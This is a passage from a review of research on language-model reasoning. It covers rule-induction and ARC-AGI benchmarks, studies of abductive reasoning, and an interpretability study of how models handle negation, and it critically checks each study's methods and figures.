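n is the number of options and t is the attempt that succeeded. The score ranges from 1 for success on the first attempt to 0 for success on the last. With five options, success on the third attempt gives 0.17, although the study's worked example gives 0.42 for this case, which doesn't follow from the formula. A separate score, also from 0 to 1, measures how well the player can state the rule.

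Seven people tried one version of each task. The table compares their scores with those of three of the six models, averaged across tasks.

| | Choosing the weapon | Finding the extra step | Stating the rule, all tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.68 | 0.60 | 0.71 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.71 | 0.30 | 0.41 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 0.69 | 0.21 | 0.29 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash | 0.46 | 0.18 | 0.13 |

The two OpenAI models matched people at choosing weapons but did much worse at finding the extra step. People's scores probably understate how well they understood the rules, because mistyping names and going to the wrong places made them less efficient. Seven people are also too few for a precise comparison.

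Zheng and colleagues tested whether the models were using the rule by varying how much relevant evidence the records contained. On several tasks, scores rose until there was just enough evidence to identify the rule, then levelled off, even when the number of relevant records doubled. One would expect this if the models were inferring the rule.

On another task, the class determined whether the role controlled the weapon's size or its colour. Scores peaked before the evidence was complete. They followed the success rate of picking at random among the weapons in the records, so the models were probably copying weapons from those records. With the full evidence, GPT-5.4-mini scored 0.35, although it never stated any part of the rule.

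The results only partly support the idea that LLMs are better at induction than deduction. GPT-5.4-mini scored 0.27 higher when it only had to name the extra step in a single reply than when it had to play the game, so carrying out the steps did cause errors. But Qwen3.5-27B scored 0.11 lower when it had to answer directly. Zheng and colleagues also cite work by Li and colleagues in which models often gave correct outputs without having worked out the underlying rule, which is not what one would expect from Cheng and colleagues' conclusion. The models in HERO'S JOURNEY could write at most 512 tokens per reply, which left little room for a chain of thought.

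### When a chain of thought hurts

More reasoning does not always help models infer a rule. Jin, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Can Hurt the Inductive Abilities of Large Language Models*, gave models short records of chess, poker, dice and blackjack games and asked them to state the rules. Some rules were standard and others were invented, such as one for a chess piece that moved any distance in a straight line and then one square diagonally.

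Most models identified more than 90% of the standard rules. On the invented rules, the four reasoning models did consistently worse than the four non-reasoning models. For one invented chess rule, GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 scored 55–65%, while their reasoning counterparts scored below 25%.

To see what went wrong, two people sorted the errors in three reasoning models' chains of thought. The shares varied between models and games:

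| Error | Share of errors |
|---|---|
| Doing arithmetic on things that are not quantities, such as card suits | 40–61% |
| Drawing a rule from too few examples without checking it | 10–29% |
| Inventing a rule with no support in the record | 11–26% |
| Asking the wrong question, for example about irrelevant features | 3–14% |
| Stopping too early or too late | 1–8% |

Jin and colleagues explain the harm with a mathematical model in which each reasoning step adjusts the current answer. If eₖ is the error after step k, then

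eₖ = (1 − γₖαₖ)eₖ₋₁ + γₖεₖ,

apart from the sign of the last term, which makes no difference because εₖ is random noise. The number αₖ measures how relevant the step is, and γₖ how far it moves the answer. A relevant step shrinks the old error but adds some noise, and a misleading step, with αₖ below zero, makes the old error larger. Jin and colleagues conclude that there is a best length of reasoning, beyond which more steps make the answer worse.

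That conclusion needs an extra assumption. If γ stays the same and the steps are equally relevant on average, the expected squared error after each step is a fixed multiple of the previous one plus a constant. A quantity that changes in this way either always falls towards a limit or always rises, so it can't fall and then rise. For a best length to exist, later steps must be worse than earlier ones, for example because the model has run out of useful questions. This may well happen, but it doesn't follow from the equation.

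The comparison between reasoning and non-reasoning models has a weakness too, because size may explain part of the gap. DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ were 32-billion-parameter versions and the Grok reasoning model was a "mini" version, while their non-reasoning counterparts were flagship models. Size is a less likely explanation for OpenAI's o3, which also did worse than GPT-4o on the invented rules. However, GPT-4o judged whether each stated rule was correct, including its own.

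*The Curse of CoT* (2025) compared direct answers with chains of thought on tasks where the model learns from examples in the prompt. Reasoning models did no better than standard models that answered directly, despite using 40 times as many tokens.

FALSIFYBENCH seems to contradict this, since its best players were reasoning models. One possible explanation is that players had to plan their own tests, and deliberate reasoning may help more with that than with spotting a pattern in a finished record. Another is that its reasoning models were newer, and the best of them were better. No study has yet run the same models on both tasks, so it is hard to tell which explanation is right.

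### The rise on ARC-AGI

Newer models have overtaken those scored so far, and ARC Prize's ARC-AGI tests show how quickly rule discovery has improved. In the first two versions, each task shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The solver has to work out the rule that turns the first grid in each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. As of early December 2025, the best commercial model ARC Prize had verified on ARC-AGI-2 scored 37.6%. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 95.8% in November 2026, according to ARC Prize results that Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*.

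Better induction may not explain all of this rise. The ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) argues that recent models have probably trained on huge numbers of similar puzzles, whether or not their developers intended it. For example, Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think used the tests' colour code in its reasoning, writing "Green (3)" and "Magenta (6)", although the prompt contained only numbers and did not mention ARC-AGI.

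ARC-AGI-3 replaces the puzzles with small games on a 64-by-64 grid. The player gets no instructions and must work out by experimenting what each action does and how to win. Ten members of the public tried each game, and the designers kept only games that at least two of them completed. The score for a level is the ratio of human actions to model actions, squared, so a model that needs twice as many actions as a person gets 25%. Later levels count for more, and a run stops once the model has taken five times as many actions as a person needed.

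When ARC-AGI-3 came out in March 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 led with 0.5%. That score means almost no progress, since a model that completed only the first level of every game, using five times as many actions as a person, would score about 0.3%. Within months Claude Opus 5 had reached 30.2%, The Decoder reported. In September, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with one test setup and 99.9% with another, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. By November GPT-6.2 Astra had reached 70.3% and 100%, in results Mowshowitz quotes.

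The two setups differ in what information is kept between turns. The standard setup, which is the same for every company's models, keeps only the notes the model writes. The adapted setup uses OpenAI's own software, which preserves the model's earlier reasoning and condenses long conversations so that the model can build on previous work. For GPT-6 Astra, the adapted setup also cost less, at $19,000 compared with $26,000 for the standard setup.

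The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* is only partly right to credit the higher score to the software around the model. That software supplies memory, but the model still has to discover the rules. Software written with particular games in mind can raise a score without giving the model a general ability to discover rules. One such program raised Claude Opus 4.6 from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game but left it at 0% on another. Keeping a model's earlier reasoning, by contrast, is useful for any long task.

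The gap between 70.3% and 100% therefore suggests that GPT-6.2 Astra can infer the rules of these games, and that most of its errors on the standard setup come from losing track of what it has worked out. People remember their reasoning as they play, so the adapted setup is arguably fairer for comparing the model with them. The standard setup is better for comparing models from different companies. François Chollet, who designed the tests, told The Decoder that using different settings for different providers creates "a potential parity issue", which he accepts if the settings and costs are clearly reported.

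ARC-AGI-3 requires many of the same skills as FALSIFYBENCH, since the player must choose informative actions and give up wrong ideas. A model that beats people at ARC-AGI-3 would probably do much better at Wason's task than GPT-5.2-Chat did. But the games have exact rules and players can quickly see their mistakes, whereas a category like "artifact" has vague boundaries. Developers may also have trained their newer models on similar games.

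Some of the successful players write their rules in a precise form, much as GPT-4 did when it wrote programs for Cheng and colleagues. GPT-6 Astra described each game's workings as logical rules in its own shorthand. The entry that won ARC Prize's first milestone prize for open-source systems used a small LLM that treated each game as a programming problem, writing and running Python code as it played.

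## How well do language models find the best explanation?

Abduction can mean thinking of possible explanations or choosing the best one from a list. *Wiring the 'Why'* (Salimi, Parnian and colleagues, 2026), a survey of more than 60 papers, calls the first task hypothesis generation and the second hypothesis selection. Many studies test only one of them but report the result as a measure of abduction in general. This may be why some researchers rank abduction as the easiest form of reasoning for LLMs, while others find that models good at deduction struggle with it.

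### Choosing an explanation and thinking of one

ART, a common test of abduction, gives a model the beginning and end of a short story and has it explain what happened in between. In one item, Alec works at a renaissance fair, and later "they had to make it seem like part of the act". The model chooses between "Alec jumped up in front of everyone" and "Alec's phone started ringing during a performance". The ringing phone is the better explanation because it would be out of place at the fair and the performers would have to cover for it. In the generation version, the model gets only the beginning and end and writes its own explanation.

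In *AbductionBench*, Salimi, Doagoye Tehrani and colleagues (2026) tested eight LLMs on both versions of ART and 26 other datasets, using 50 items from each. The models ranged from the very small Qwen 3.5 2B to GPT-5.6 Luna and Gemini 3.8 Flash. The datasets cover ten domains, including medicine, cybersecurity, detective stories and formal logic. The table gives the models' average scores on ART and on e-CARE, a test about everyday causes. The last row comes from the survey and gives the best model's results on DDXPlus, a medical dataset.

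| Dataset | Measure | Selecting | Generating |
|---|---|---|---|
| ART | Average accuracy | 84.5% | 38.2% |
| e-CARE | Average accuracy | 82.8% | 47.5% |
| DDXPlus | Correct diagnosis among the top three | 98.7% | 63.0% |

The gap between the selection and generation scores on ART is probably inflated. With two options, guessing scores 50% on the selection version but close to zero on the generation version. Another LLM also graded each generated explanation against a single reference answer, so a different but equally good explanation could count as wrong. For example, a horse bolting across the stage would also explain why Alec's colleagues had to pretend. The survey by Salimi and colleagues instead measured how often a model's explanation beat the human-written one in a direct comparison. GPT-5.4 and Llama 3.1 70B each won 71.3% of the time on ART, so strong models can write sensible explanations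 for these stories.

The two e-CARE tasks may test different things. In the published version, the selection task has the model choose the cause of an event, while the generation task gives it the cause and has it explain why that cause has that effect. DDXPlus is better evidence that generating an explanation is harder than selecting one, since a patient's illness does not depend on how someone chose to finish a story.

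Choosing between two short explanations may not take much reasoning, and it seems to take much less than weighing many clues against several suspects. Salimi and colleagues also tested Jev, a commercial system that picks from a list of options without writing any text. It scored 86.7% on ART and 88.0% on e-CARE, close to the best LLMs. On True Detective, a set of long mystery stories, it scored only 36.0%, compared with 73.3% for the best LLM. Jev's high scores are hard to interpret, however, because its developer has not disclosed its design or training data.

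### Evidence that arrives in stages

In 21 of the 27 datasets that Salimi and colleagues included, the model receives all the evidence at once. Doctors and detectives usually receive it gradually, and the other six datasets are closer to this. In five of them, the model chooses which questions to ask or tests to run, so what it learns depends on those choices. In the sixth, evidence arrives in a fixed order and the model names its preferred explanation after each batch.

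In the fixed-order task, adapted from a cybersecurity test called AthenaBench, models try to identify the hacking group behind a set of attacks. Each case has 15 to 25 pieces of evidence about the group's motives, techniques and past incidents, spread over four to six turns. The eight models completed 50 episodes each. In 78.5% of the 400 episodes, the model named the same group on every turn. The model changed from a wrong first answer to a right final answer in only seven episodes, and from right to wrong in two.

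The first answer was usually wrong, so keeping it was usually a mistake. The models ended with the right group in only 79 episodes. Even if they kept the same answer throughout all 79, there were at least 235 other episodes (59%) in which a model named one wrong group from start to finish. Revising more often did not guarantee success either, as Qwen 3.5 2B changed its answer in 48% of its episodes and never found the right group.

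Salimi and colleagues conclude that models "anchor" on the explanation they form from the first evidence. The models may instead have learned too little about the hacking groups. A model that has never learned what distinguishes one group from another has no basis for switching, however much evidence it is given. Giving the same models all the evidence at once would help separate the two explanations. If they then named the right group much more often, the cause would be their early answers, but if they did no better, it would more likely be missing knowledge.

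Models also did badly when they had to ask for evidence. The best score was 58% on VivaBench, a simulated oral exam in medical diagnosis. On Cloud-OpsBench, which tests fault-finding in cloud software, the best score was 10% and four of the eight models scored zero. The questions seemed to get worse as the episodes went on. For Gemini 3.8 Flash, the share of relevant actions fell from 52% at the first step to 25% at the last one measured. Part of this decline occurs because easy cases end early and only the hard ones reach the later steps.

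Episodes in which the model's first action was a relevant question ended in a correct answer 39.7% of the time, compared with 16.6% for the others. This does not prove that the first question caused the difference, since a model that understands a case will both ask better questions and give better answers.

The DDXPlus results are a reason for caution about the interactive scores. Gemini 3.8 Flash had the highest average across all the datasets, but on DDXPlus it chose the right diagnosis in only 22% of cases, half as often as the much smaller Gemma 4 E2B. A keyword search through each patient's questionnaire answered the models' questions, and it may have handled some phrasings poorly.

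For all these multi-turn results, Salimi and colleagues turned off the models' built-in reasoning, or set it to the minimum for Gemini 3.8 Flash, which cannot run without it. The results therefore show how the models revise and investigate when they answer directly, and a model that can think for longer between turns might do better. The researchers also ran each episode only once.

### Do longer chains of thought help?

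On the datasets that supply all the evidence at once, Salimi and colleagues also asked the models to write out chains of thought and counted the steps. Accuracy was lower when the chains were longer. On short problems, GPT-5.6 Luna was right 78.5% of the time when it wrote two steps and 53.1% when it wrote eight. Gemini 3.8 Flash fell from 74.2% at six steps to 47.9% at twelve. But very short chains were not always best, since Gemma 4 31B scored 18.4% with one step and 78.6% with six.

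A model may write more steps because a problem is hard, and hard problems have lower scores anyway, so these results don't show that extra steps cause errors. Salimi and colleagues acknowledge this. Their comparison with direct answers has the same limitation, because the direct-answer score is an average over easy and hard items, whereas the eight-step score covers only the items on which the model wrote eight steps.

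*Thinking effort aligns between humans and reasoning models in abductive reasoning* (Arthur, 2026) provides evidence that longer chains of thought mark harder items. Arthur had 120 people each answer 40 of 160 ART items and timed them. Seven reasoning models answered the same items, and Arthur counted the tokens in their chains of thought. The models wrote more on the items that took people longer, even when Arthur controlled for item length. The correlation ranged from 0.23 for Qwen3-32B to 0.55 for GPT-OSS-120B.

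Arthur also varied the amount of reasoning directly, which is a better way to measure its effect. GPT-OSS-20B answered all 160 items once at low reasoning effort and once at high. Overall accuracy rose only slightly, from 82.5% to 86.3%, but on the 52 items that people found hardest, it rose from 53.8% to 69.2%. That is a gain of only eight items for one small model, though it is in the opposite direction from the AbductionBench correlation.

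Asking for a chain of thought can lower a model's score on some tasks. Salimi and colleagues gave the models the same items with and without this instruction, so the difficulty of the items cannot explain the difference. They tested Gemma 4 E4B on two datasets based on formal logic. The instruction raised its score from 30.0% to 64.0% on NeuLR, but lowered it from 40.0% to 2.7% on UniADILR, where the model has to supply a missing hypothesis. UniADILR counts only exact matches as correct, so part of that drop may come from how the model worded its answers. The instruction also lowered GPT-5.6 Luna's score from 76.7% to 64.7% on a test of hypotheses in materials science.

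### Do people and models find the same problems hard?

The people in Arthur's experiment were right 78.8% of the time. All the models scored higher, from 82.5% to 89.4%, though the people were told to answer as quickly as they could while staying accurate. People and models tended to fail on the same items. People's accuracy was 82.5% on the items DeepSeek-R1 got right and 47.8% on those it got wrong.

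Arthur argues that these shared errors are evidence against memorization, because a model that had memorized the answers would answer nearly every item correctly. This is a fair argument against wholesale memorization, but it does not show that people and models reason alike. Some items may be ambiguous. On the items that most models failed, people chose the official answer about half the time, possibly because both options are reasonable. Ambiguity would make people hesitate, make models write more, and cause errors in both.

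The correlation in effort is also weaker evidence of a shared method than it may seem. DeepSeek-V3, which has no reasoning training, showed a correlation of 0.20, and the difference between this and DeepSeek-R1's correlation was not statistically significant. Several critics of a similar earlier study of seven other reasoning tasks doubted that such correlations reveal anything about how the brain or the model works. Arthur does not claim that the mechanisms are the same.

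### The simplest explanation

Everyday stories let a model use information from its training about things like phones and fairs. Sun and Saparov remove most of that help by using invented worlds, where the model has to explain observations about a tree of made-up categories when some of the statements describing the tree are missing.

In one problem, David and Brian are sorples, all sorples are dropants, and all dropants are gompers. Angela is also a gomper, but nothing places her in a lower category. The observations are that all three are "rainy". The answer key has a single hypothesis, that every gomper is rainy, which explains all three observations. The table compares it with other possible answers. The answer key averages 3 uses per hypothesis, so the economy score introduced earlier is an answer's average uses per hypothesis divided by 3.

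| Proposed hypotheses | Explains everything? | Average uses | Economy score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every gomper is rainy | Yes | 3 | 1 |
| Every sorple is rainy; Angela is rainy | Yes | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| David is rainy; Brian is rainy; Angela is rainy | Yes | 1 | 0.33 |
| Everything rainy is a gomper | No | – | 0 |

The third answer just repeats the observations, and the fourth has the rule backwards. Sun and Saparov found both kinds of error in the models' answers, but the most common error was adding hypotheses that the tree made unnecessary. On the sorple problem, for example, one model correctly answered that every gomper is rainy and then added that every dropant is rainy, which already follows.

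When the tree consisted of a single category (height 1) and only one hypothesis was missing, every model scored above 80%, even when answers had to match the key exactly. Accuracy fell as the trees grew. With several missing hypotheses, most models fell from above 80% at height 1 to below 50% at height 2, although the average number of hypotheses rose only from 3.0 to 3.5. At height 4, a typical problem had 47 statements, 20 observations and between six and seven missing hypotheses. Every model still explained all the observations in at least 20% of these problems, but very rarely found the simplest explanation. The reasoning models GPT-5.4 and o3 did better than Llama 3 70B at all heights, but they too explained the observations more often than they found the simplest set of hypotheses.

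It is debatable whether the second answer in the table is worse than the first. If every gomper is rainy, then every sorple is rainy and so is Angela. The broader claim therefore cannot be more probable than the narrower pair, because it is false whenever the pair is false and could be false in other cases too. The narrower answer is at least as good if the standard is that no rival explanation should be more probable. Sun and Saparov justify their score by assuming that a theory that needs fewer new assumptions is more probable. This suits a program-generated world with one hidden general rule, but a model that gives the narrower answer may be cautious rather than confused.

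In a check against human judgement, three people with graduate degrees in science or engineering each chose the best of three explanations for 100 problems. The economy score picked the majority's choice 79% of the time, compared with 33% for a random pick. But the judges had been told to choose a concise explanation, so the result shows that the score measures conciseness well without showing how much people value conciseness when nobody asks for it.

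### A good guess but an invalid deduction

An argument of the form "all A are B; x is B; so x is A" shows the difference between abduction and deduction. As a deduction, it is invalid, like the earlier argument about John Paul II and the Vatican. Changing the conclusion to "so perhaps x is A" turns it into the abduction that Peirce described, because the hypothesis that x is A would explain why x is B.

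How good the guess is depends on how common B is. When all A are B, Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for updating a probability, gives

P(A given B) = P(A) / P(B).

Suppose 5 of 100 balls came from a bag that held only white balls. If 10 of the 100 are white, learning that a ball is white raises the probability that it came from the bag from 5% to 50%. If 90 are white, the probability rises only to 5.6%. The observation supports the hypothesis in both cases, but much more strongly when white balls are rare.

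Abe, Ando and colleagues (2026), in *Abductive Reasoning with Syllogistic Forms in Large Language Models*, turned syllogisms into 216 abduction problems and 216 matching deduction problems. Each abduction problem gives a rule and an observation, such as "All things that were in the bag are white" and "These balls are white". The model then chooses between a hypothesis ("These balls were in the bag"), its negation, and "Neither is a good explanation". All four models did worse on abduction than on deduction, with or without eight worked examples in the prompt:

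| Model | Abduction, no examples | Deduction, no examples | Abduction, eight examples | Deduction, eight examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 31.0% | 33.8% | 29.6% | 46.3% |
| GPT-4 | 41.7% | 72.2% | 28.7% | 95.8% |
| Llama 3 8B | 37.5% | 43.5% | 28.7% | 49.5% |
| Llama 3 70B | 37.0% | 53.2% | 75.5% | 84.7% |

Without examples, GPT-4 answered 41.7% of the abduction problems correctly. In half of the problems, one of the hypotheses explained the observation, and GPT-4 got 83% of these right. In the other half, the correct answer was "Neither", and it got all of these wrong. GPT-4 could recognise an explanation, but it also accepted hypotheses that did not explain the observation.

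Some of these errors were valid deductions. From "All things that are waterproof are sold at the shop" and "These shoes are waterproof", it follows that the shoes are sold at the shop. But being sold there does not explain why they are waterproof, so the right answer is "Neither". GPT-4 chose the deductive conclusion in every problem of this form. When Abe and colleagues re-marked all its abduction answers as if the questions had been about deduction, its score rose to 51.9%, so GPT-4 was partly doing deduction instead of abduction. It also chose negative hypotheses too often when the rule or observation contained "no" or "not". It chose them 67.9% of the time, although they were right in only 16.7% of cases.

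These models are old and were limited to ten tokens per answer, which ruled out a chain of thought. Llama 3 70B's score rose from 37.0% to 75.5% when it was given examples, which suggests that much of the difficulty was understanding what the task required. The problems also don't include how common white balls are, so they test whether a model recognises the form of an explanation, not whether it can judge which explanation is best.

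In their survey, Salimi and colleagues pooled results from three studies and found a similar order. Median accuracy was 80.0% for deduction, 42.5% for abduction and 28.8% for induction. The experiments used different datasets, so the medians may reflect which tests researchers chose. Models that did well at deduction did not reliably do well at abduction, but few of the experiments tested the same model in the same way on both.

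### Imitated explanations

Floridi, Morley and colleagues (2025) argue in *What Kind of Reasoning (if any) is an LLM actually doing?* that LLMs do not perform abduction at all. A model is trained to predict the next token in human writing, which is full of explanations. It therefore learns what explanations sound like and which causes usually go with which effects. When someone asks why something happened, it continues the text using these patterns. The result looks like abduction because the people who wrote the training text had performed abduction.

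Floridi and colleagues give the example of asking an LLM, "Why might my car not start on a cold morning?" The LLM might suggest a weak battery or thick engine oil, and then add that "based on your description" the battery is the most likely cause, although the user has described nothing except a cold morning. Floridi and colleagues see this closing judgement as a conversational habit learned from the training text. They also expect LLMs to offer an explanation when they should admit ignorance, and call this "over-abduction". GPT-4's results without examples fit this well, because it picked a hypothesis every time the right answer was "Neither". But the tendency is not fixed, since Llama 3 70B correctly chose "Neither" in 63% of such problems after seeing eight examples.

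The argument's weak point is the step from how models are trained to what they can do. Models are trained to predict the next token, but this does not settle how they compute the prediction. The last page of a detective story may be easier to predict for a model that has worked out who did it. Partly random output does not rule out orderly reasoning either. Floridi and colleagues themselves describe a man who wears a suit whenever his morning coin toss comes up heads. His clothes look random to anyone who doesn't know the result of the toss, but they follow an exact rule. Similarly, a model could weigh the evidence in an orderly way and then choose its words partly at random.

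Their claim also risks becoming untestable. When a model does well on a reasoning task, they suggest that it has seen many similar examples, and when it does badly, they take this as a sign it cannot reason. If every success counts as imitation, no result could count against the claim. However, they make one testable prediction, that the appearance of reasoning can break down in truly new situations.

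A fair test would use cases where familiar explanations are no help. Researchers could invent a machine with faults unlike those of any real machine, describe how it works, and write pairs of cases that differ only in one clue that changes the best explanation. A model that repeats typical explanations would tend to give the same answer to both cases, while one that uses the evidence would change its answer. If a model switched correctly on nearly all the pairs, including those with many clues, that would be strong evidence against the claim that it only imitates.

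Existing results only partly show whether language models perform abduction or just match patterns. No training text explains why sorples are rainy, yet every model that Sun and Saparov tested could solve the simplest of their problems most of the time. This counts against the idea that models only repeat the usual causes of familiar events, although generalising from three cases is itself a common pattern in human writing. The newest models' success at the unfamiliar games of ARC-AGI-3, where a player has to form guesses and test them, is stronger evidence, unless the models trained on similar games. However, Floridi and colleagues would expect the sharp fall in accuracy on larger trees and the rarity of revision on AthenaBench, but a model that performs abduction unreliably would produce the same results.

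Evidence from inside the models would be more direct. If researchers found that a model represents several competing explanations while it works on a problem, and that strengthening one changes the model's answer as expected, it would be hard to argue that only the wording resembles abduction. According to the survey by Salimi and colleagues, it is still largely unknown how models represent and compare competing hypotheses.

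## What goes wrong when a question contains "not"?

A language model asked "What is not the capital of Spain?" may answer "Madrid". Researchers have measured how often this happens and studied how the word "not" changes the model's internal computation. Few topics in LLM reasoning have this kind of internal evidence, and it is still missing for abduction.

### Repeating the original answer

For *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?*, Yoon, Lim and colleagues (2026) built pairs of questions that differ only in a negation. They took questions from six existing benchmarks: two about facts, two that require reasoning about people and events in a text, and two about pictures. A program then added "not", "n't", "never" or "by no means" to make the negated versions. One pair is "Who is the father-in-law of Vita Herrera?" and "Who is not the father-in-law of Vita Herrera?" They discarded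 about 17% of the pairs as faulty, mostly because "never" had changed the meaning, which left 105,048 pairs.

Eight models answered both questions of each pair in a test set about half that size. For the pairs where a model got the original question right, Yoon and colleagues counted how often it gave the same answer to the negated question.

| Model | Original questions answered correctly | Same answer repeated under negation |
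|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 39.3% | 71.1% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 32.6% | 60.9% |
| OLMo 3 7B | 32.4% | 54.0% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 41.9% | 52.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 52.3% | 52.0% |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 47.2% | 47.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 54.3% | 39.7% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 44.8% | 37.4% |

The rates varied a lot between benchmarks. Claude Sonnet 5 repeated its answer in 26% of cases on one picture benchmark and 65% on one reasoning benchmark. When models did change their answer, the new one was nearly always of the right kind, such as another city.

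When "not" was added to a question, models repeated their original answer more often if they had been more confident in it. This is surprising, because someone who is sure that Madrid is the capital of Spain should find it easy to name a city that isn't.

Models also favoured certain answers to negated questions. A model that says "Paris" whenever it is asked for a city that is not a given country's capital will usually be right, but it will be wrong about France. Yoon and colleagues found that, in 42 of 44 combinations of model and benchmark, models repeated the original answer more often when it was also their most common answer under negation than when it was not. Part of this difference may come from the comparison itself, since repeated answers count towards which answer is most common.

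### Could the models be reading "not" as a slip?

Almost any city is a correct answer to "What is not the capital of Spain?", so the question seems pointless. A sensible reader might take "not" for a typo and answer the question the writer probably meant. If models do the same, "Madrid" is a reasonable guess at what the user wants.

The study does not rule this out. An LLM checked whether each negated question was grammatical and clear, but it was instructed not to reject questions for being unusual. Yoon and colleagues also didn't collect answers from people, so we don't know how often a person would say "Madrid".

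Other evidence suggests that odd wording is only part of the explanation. In *This is not a Dataset*, García-Ferrero, Altuna and colleagues (2023) had two native English speakers judge 220 computer-generated sentences, such as "Officers are not members of laws in any context." One speaker thought a person might plausibly produce only 20% of the sentences, and the other speaker put the figure at 46%. Yet their true-or-false judgements matched the answer key about 90% of the time. People can evidently take an odd sentence literally, at least when they are asked whether it is true.

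Small models also make errors when the negation is natural and no reader would take it for a slip. Zhou, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *How Language Models Process Negation*, found that some models completed "An animal that cannot fly is a" with "bird". Claude Sonnet 5 changed its answer in 60% of cases, so it does not consistently ignore a stray "not".

Yoon and colleagues also do not say whether they let the models reason before answering. This matters most for Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Luna, which can both write a chain of thought. The open-weight models whose internals they studied were almost certainly answering directly, because they analyzed the point where the prompt ends and the answer begins. The repetition rates are best read as showing what models do when they answer an unusual question quickly.

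### What "not" does inside the model

An LLM processes a prompt in a series of layers, each of which updates a long list of numbers for every token. In each layer, attention heads copy information from earlier tokens to later ones, and neurons then transform the information at each token. The model predicts the start of its answer from the numbers at the last token of the prompt.

To find out which parts matter, Yoon and colleagues used activation patching. They ran a model on a question with and without "not", copied one part of the computation from one run into the other, and checked whether the model's preference changed. They measured that preference as

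g = log P(alternative answer) − log P(original answer),

so g is high when the model prefers "Paris" to "Madrid". The effect of restoring a part to its state without "not" is then

shift = (g with "not" − g after patching) / (g with "not" − g without "not").

A shift of 0% means the change made no difference, and 100% means the model's preference returned fully to what it was without "not". Most of the analysis concerns Gemma 3 12B and uses cases where the model handled the negation correctly.

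Information about "not" reaches the last token mostly indirectly. In the early layers it passes mainly to the words that name the kind of answer, such as "the capital of". In the middle layers it moves from these and other words to the last token. The direct path from "not" to the last token had an effect of only 1.3%.

Adding "not" to a question shifts the model's activations at the last token in much the same direction, whatever the question is about. Yoon and colleagues call this direction the negation signal. When they subtracted it from the activations for a negated question, the model went back to its original answer in up to 48.6% of cases. The effect appeared much weaker in Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3.5 9B.

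The negation signal has three effects in later layers:

- Some attention heads normally look up the original answer by reading words such as "Spain". They now read those words less, which weakens "Madrid".
- Other heads strengthen the general category, so that the answer is still a city.
- Certain neurons favour particular members of the category, such as "Paris". They tend to favour the same ones whatever the original answer was.

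The researchers tested this account by restoring the most important heads and neurons to the state they were in when the question didn't contain "not". They then compared the effect with that of restoring randomly chosen heads and neurons.

| Parts restored | Shift | Shift with random parts |
|---|---|---|
| Five attention heads | 21.4% | 2.1% |
| 256 neurons | 24.7% | 0.1% |
| Both | 35.2% | 2.2% |

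Restoring these few parts moved the preference about a third of the way back, even though the layers concerned have more than 350,000 neurons. The parts clearly matter, but much of the effect of "not" must lie elsewhere.

The model lowers the score of the original answer, "Madrid", raises the scores of some alternatives, and gives the answer with the highest score. This process doesn't require the model to identify "Madrid" and then choose something else. A model can therefore respond to "not" and still answer "Madrid" if that answer's score remains the highest.

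The same process occurred in the failures, but it was weaker. When the model succeeded, adding "not" to the question reduced the share of attention that one head gave to words like "Spain" from 36% to 9%. The share fell only from 38% to 17% when the model failed. Yoon and colleagues then artificially strengthened the correction in 606 cases where the model had repeated its answer. Doubling the change in the 256 neurons cut the repetition rate to 58.6%, and also removing the look-up heads' contribution cut it to 57.6%.

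Yoon and colleagues suggest that the correction fails when the original answer has too much support. This would explain why confident answers are harder to overturn, but their most direct test did not confirm it. They measured how much the look-up heads contributed to the original answer when the question had no "not". If the explanation were right, this contribution should have been larger in the cases that failed once "not" was added. It was no larger in any of the four models, and in Gemma 3 4B it was smaller. The extra support may come from another part of the model, or confident answers may be harder to overturn for some other reason.

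### Training a stronger correction

Yoon and colleagues used their account to design a training method, Adaptive Logit Inversion Training (ALiT). A logit is the raw score a model gives each possible token before turning the scores into probabilities. ALiT takes the change in scores that "not" already causes and makes it larger:

target scores = scores without "not" + β × (scores with "not" − scores without "not").

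At β = 1, the target is the model's existing behavior. ALiT corrects more confident answers more strongly. It uses the smallest β, up to 20, at which another token leads the original answer by at least as much as that answer originally led the runner-up.

Suppose a model scores "Madrid" 10 and "Paris" 6 for the ordinary question, a lead of 4. Adding "not" lowers "Madrid" by 2 points to 8 and raises "Paris" by 1 to 7, so "Madrid" still leads. Multiplying these changes by 2⅔ brings "Madrid" down to about 4.7 and "Paris" up to about 8.7, so "Paris" now leads by 4. The model is then trained to produce scores like these for the negated question. Training also penalises any change in its answers to ordinary questions.

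The researchers trained Gemma 3 12B on one of the fact benchmarks. On new questions from that benchmark, the share of answers that changed when the question was negated rose from 58.1% to 96.6%. The next table shows results on the other five benchmarks and includes three standard training methods. "Variety" is the share of answers in a category other than the most common one.

| Training method | Answer changed | New answer of the right kind | Variety |
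|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47% | 97% | 80% |
| ALiT | 85% | 98% | 76% |
| Imitating a supplied alternative | 87% | 99% | 39% |
| Penalising the original answer | 89% | 58% | 84% |
| Learning to prefer an alternative to the original | 99% | 53% | 84% |

Penalising the original answer got rid of "Madrid", but the replacement was often not a city. Imitating a supplied alternative kept the answers in the right category, but the model overused a few of them. ALiT avoided both problems, and the model's average on four general tests fell only slightly, from 78.0% to 77.7%.

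It is less clear how well ALiT deals with favourite answers. Yoon and colleagues report that answers changed in 40.2% of cases where the original answer was the model's favourite and in 67.1% of the others. These figures cannot both be right if the overall rate is 85% or more, because an overall rate cannot be higher than the rates in both groups. All the test questions had the same artificial form as the training questions, so the results do not show whether ALiT would help with negation in ordinary documents, or with prohibitions such as "do not delete this file".

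### Shortcuts in the later layers

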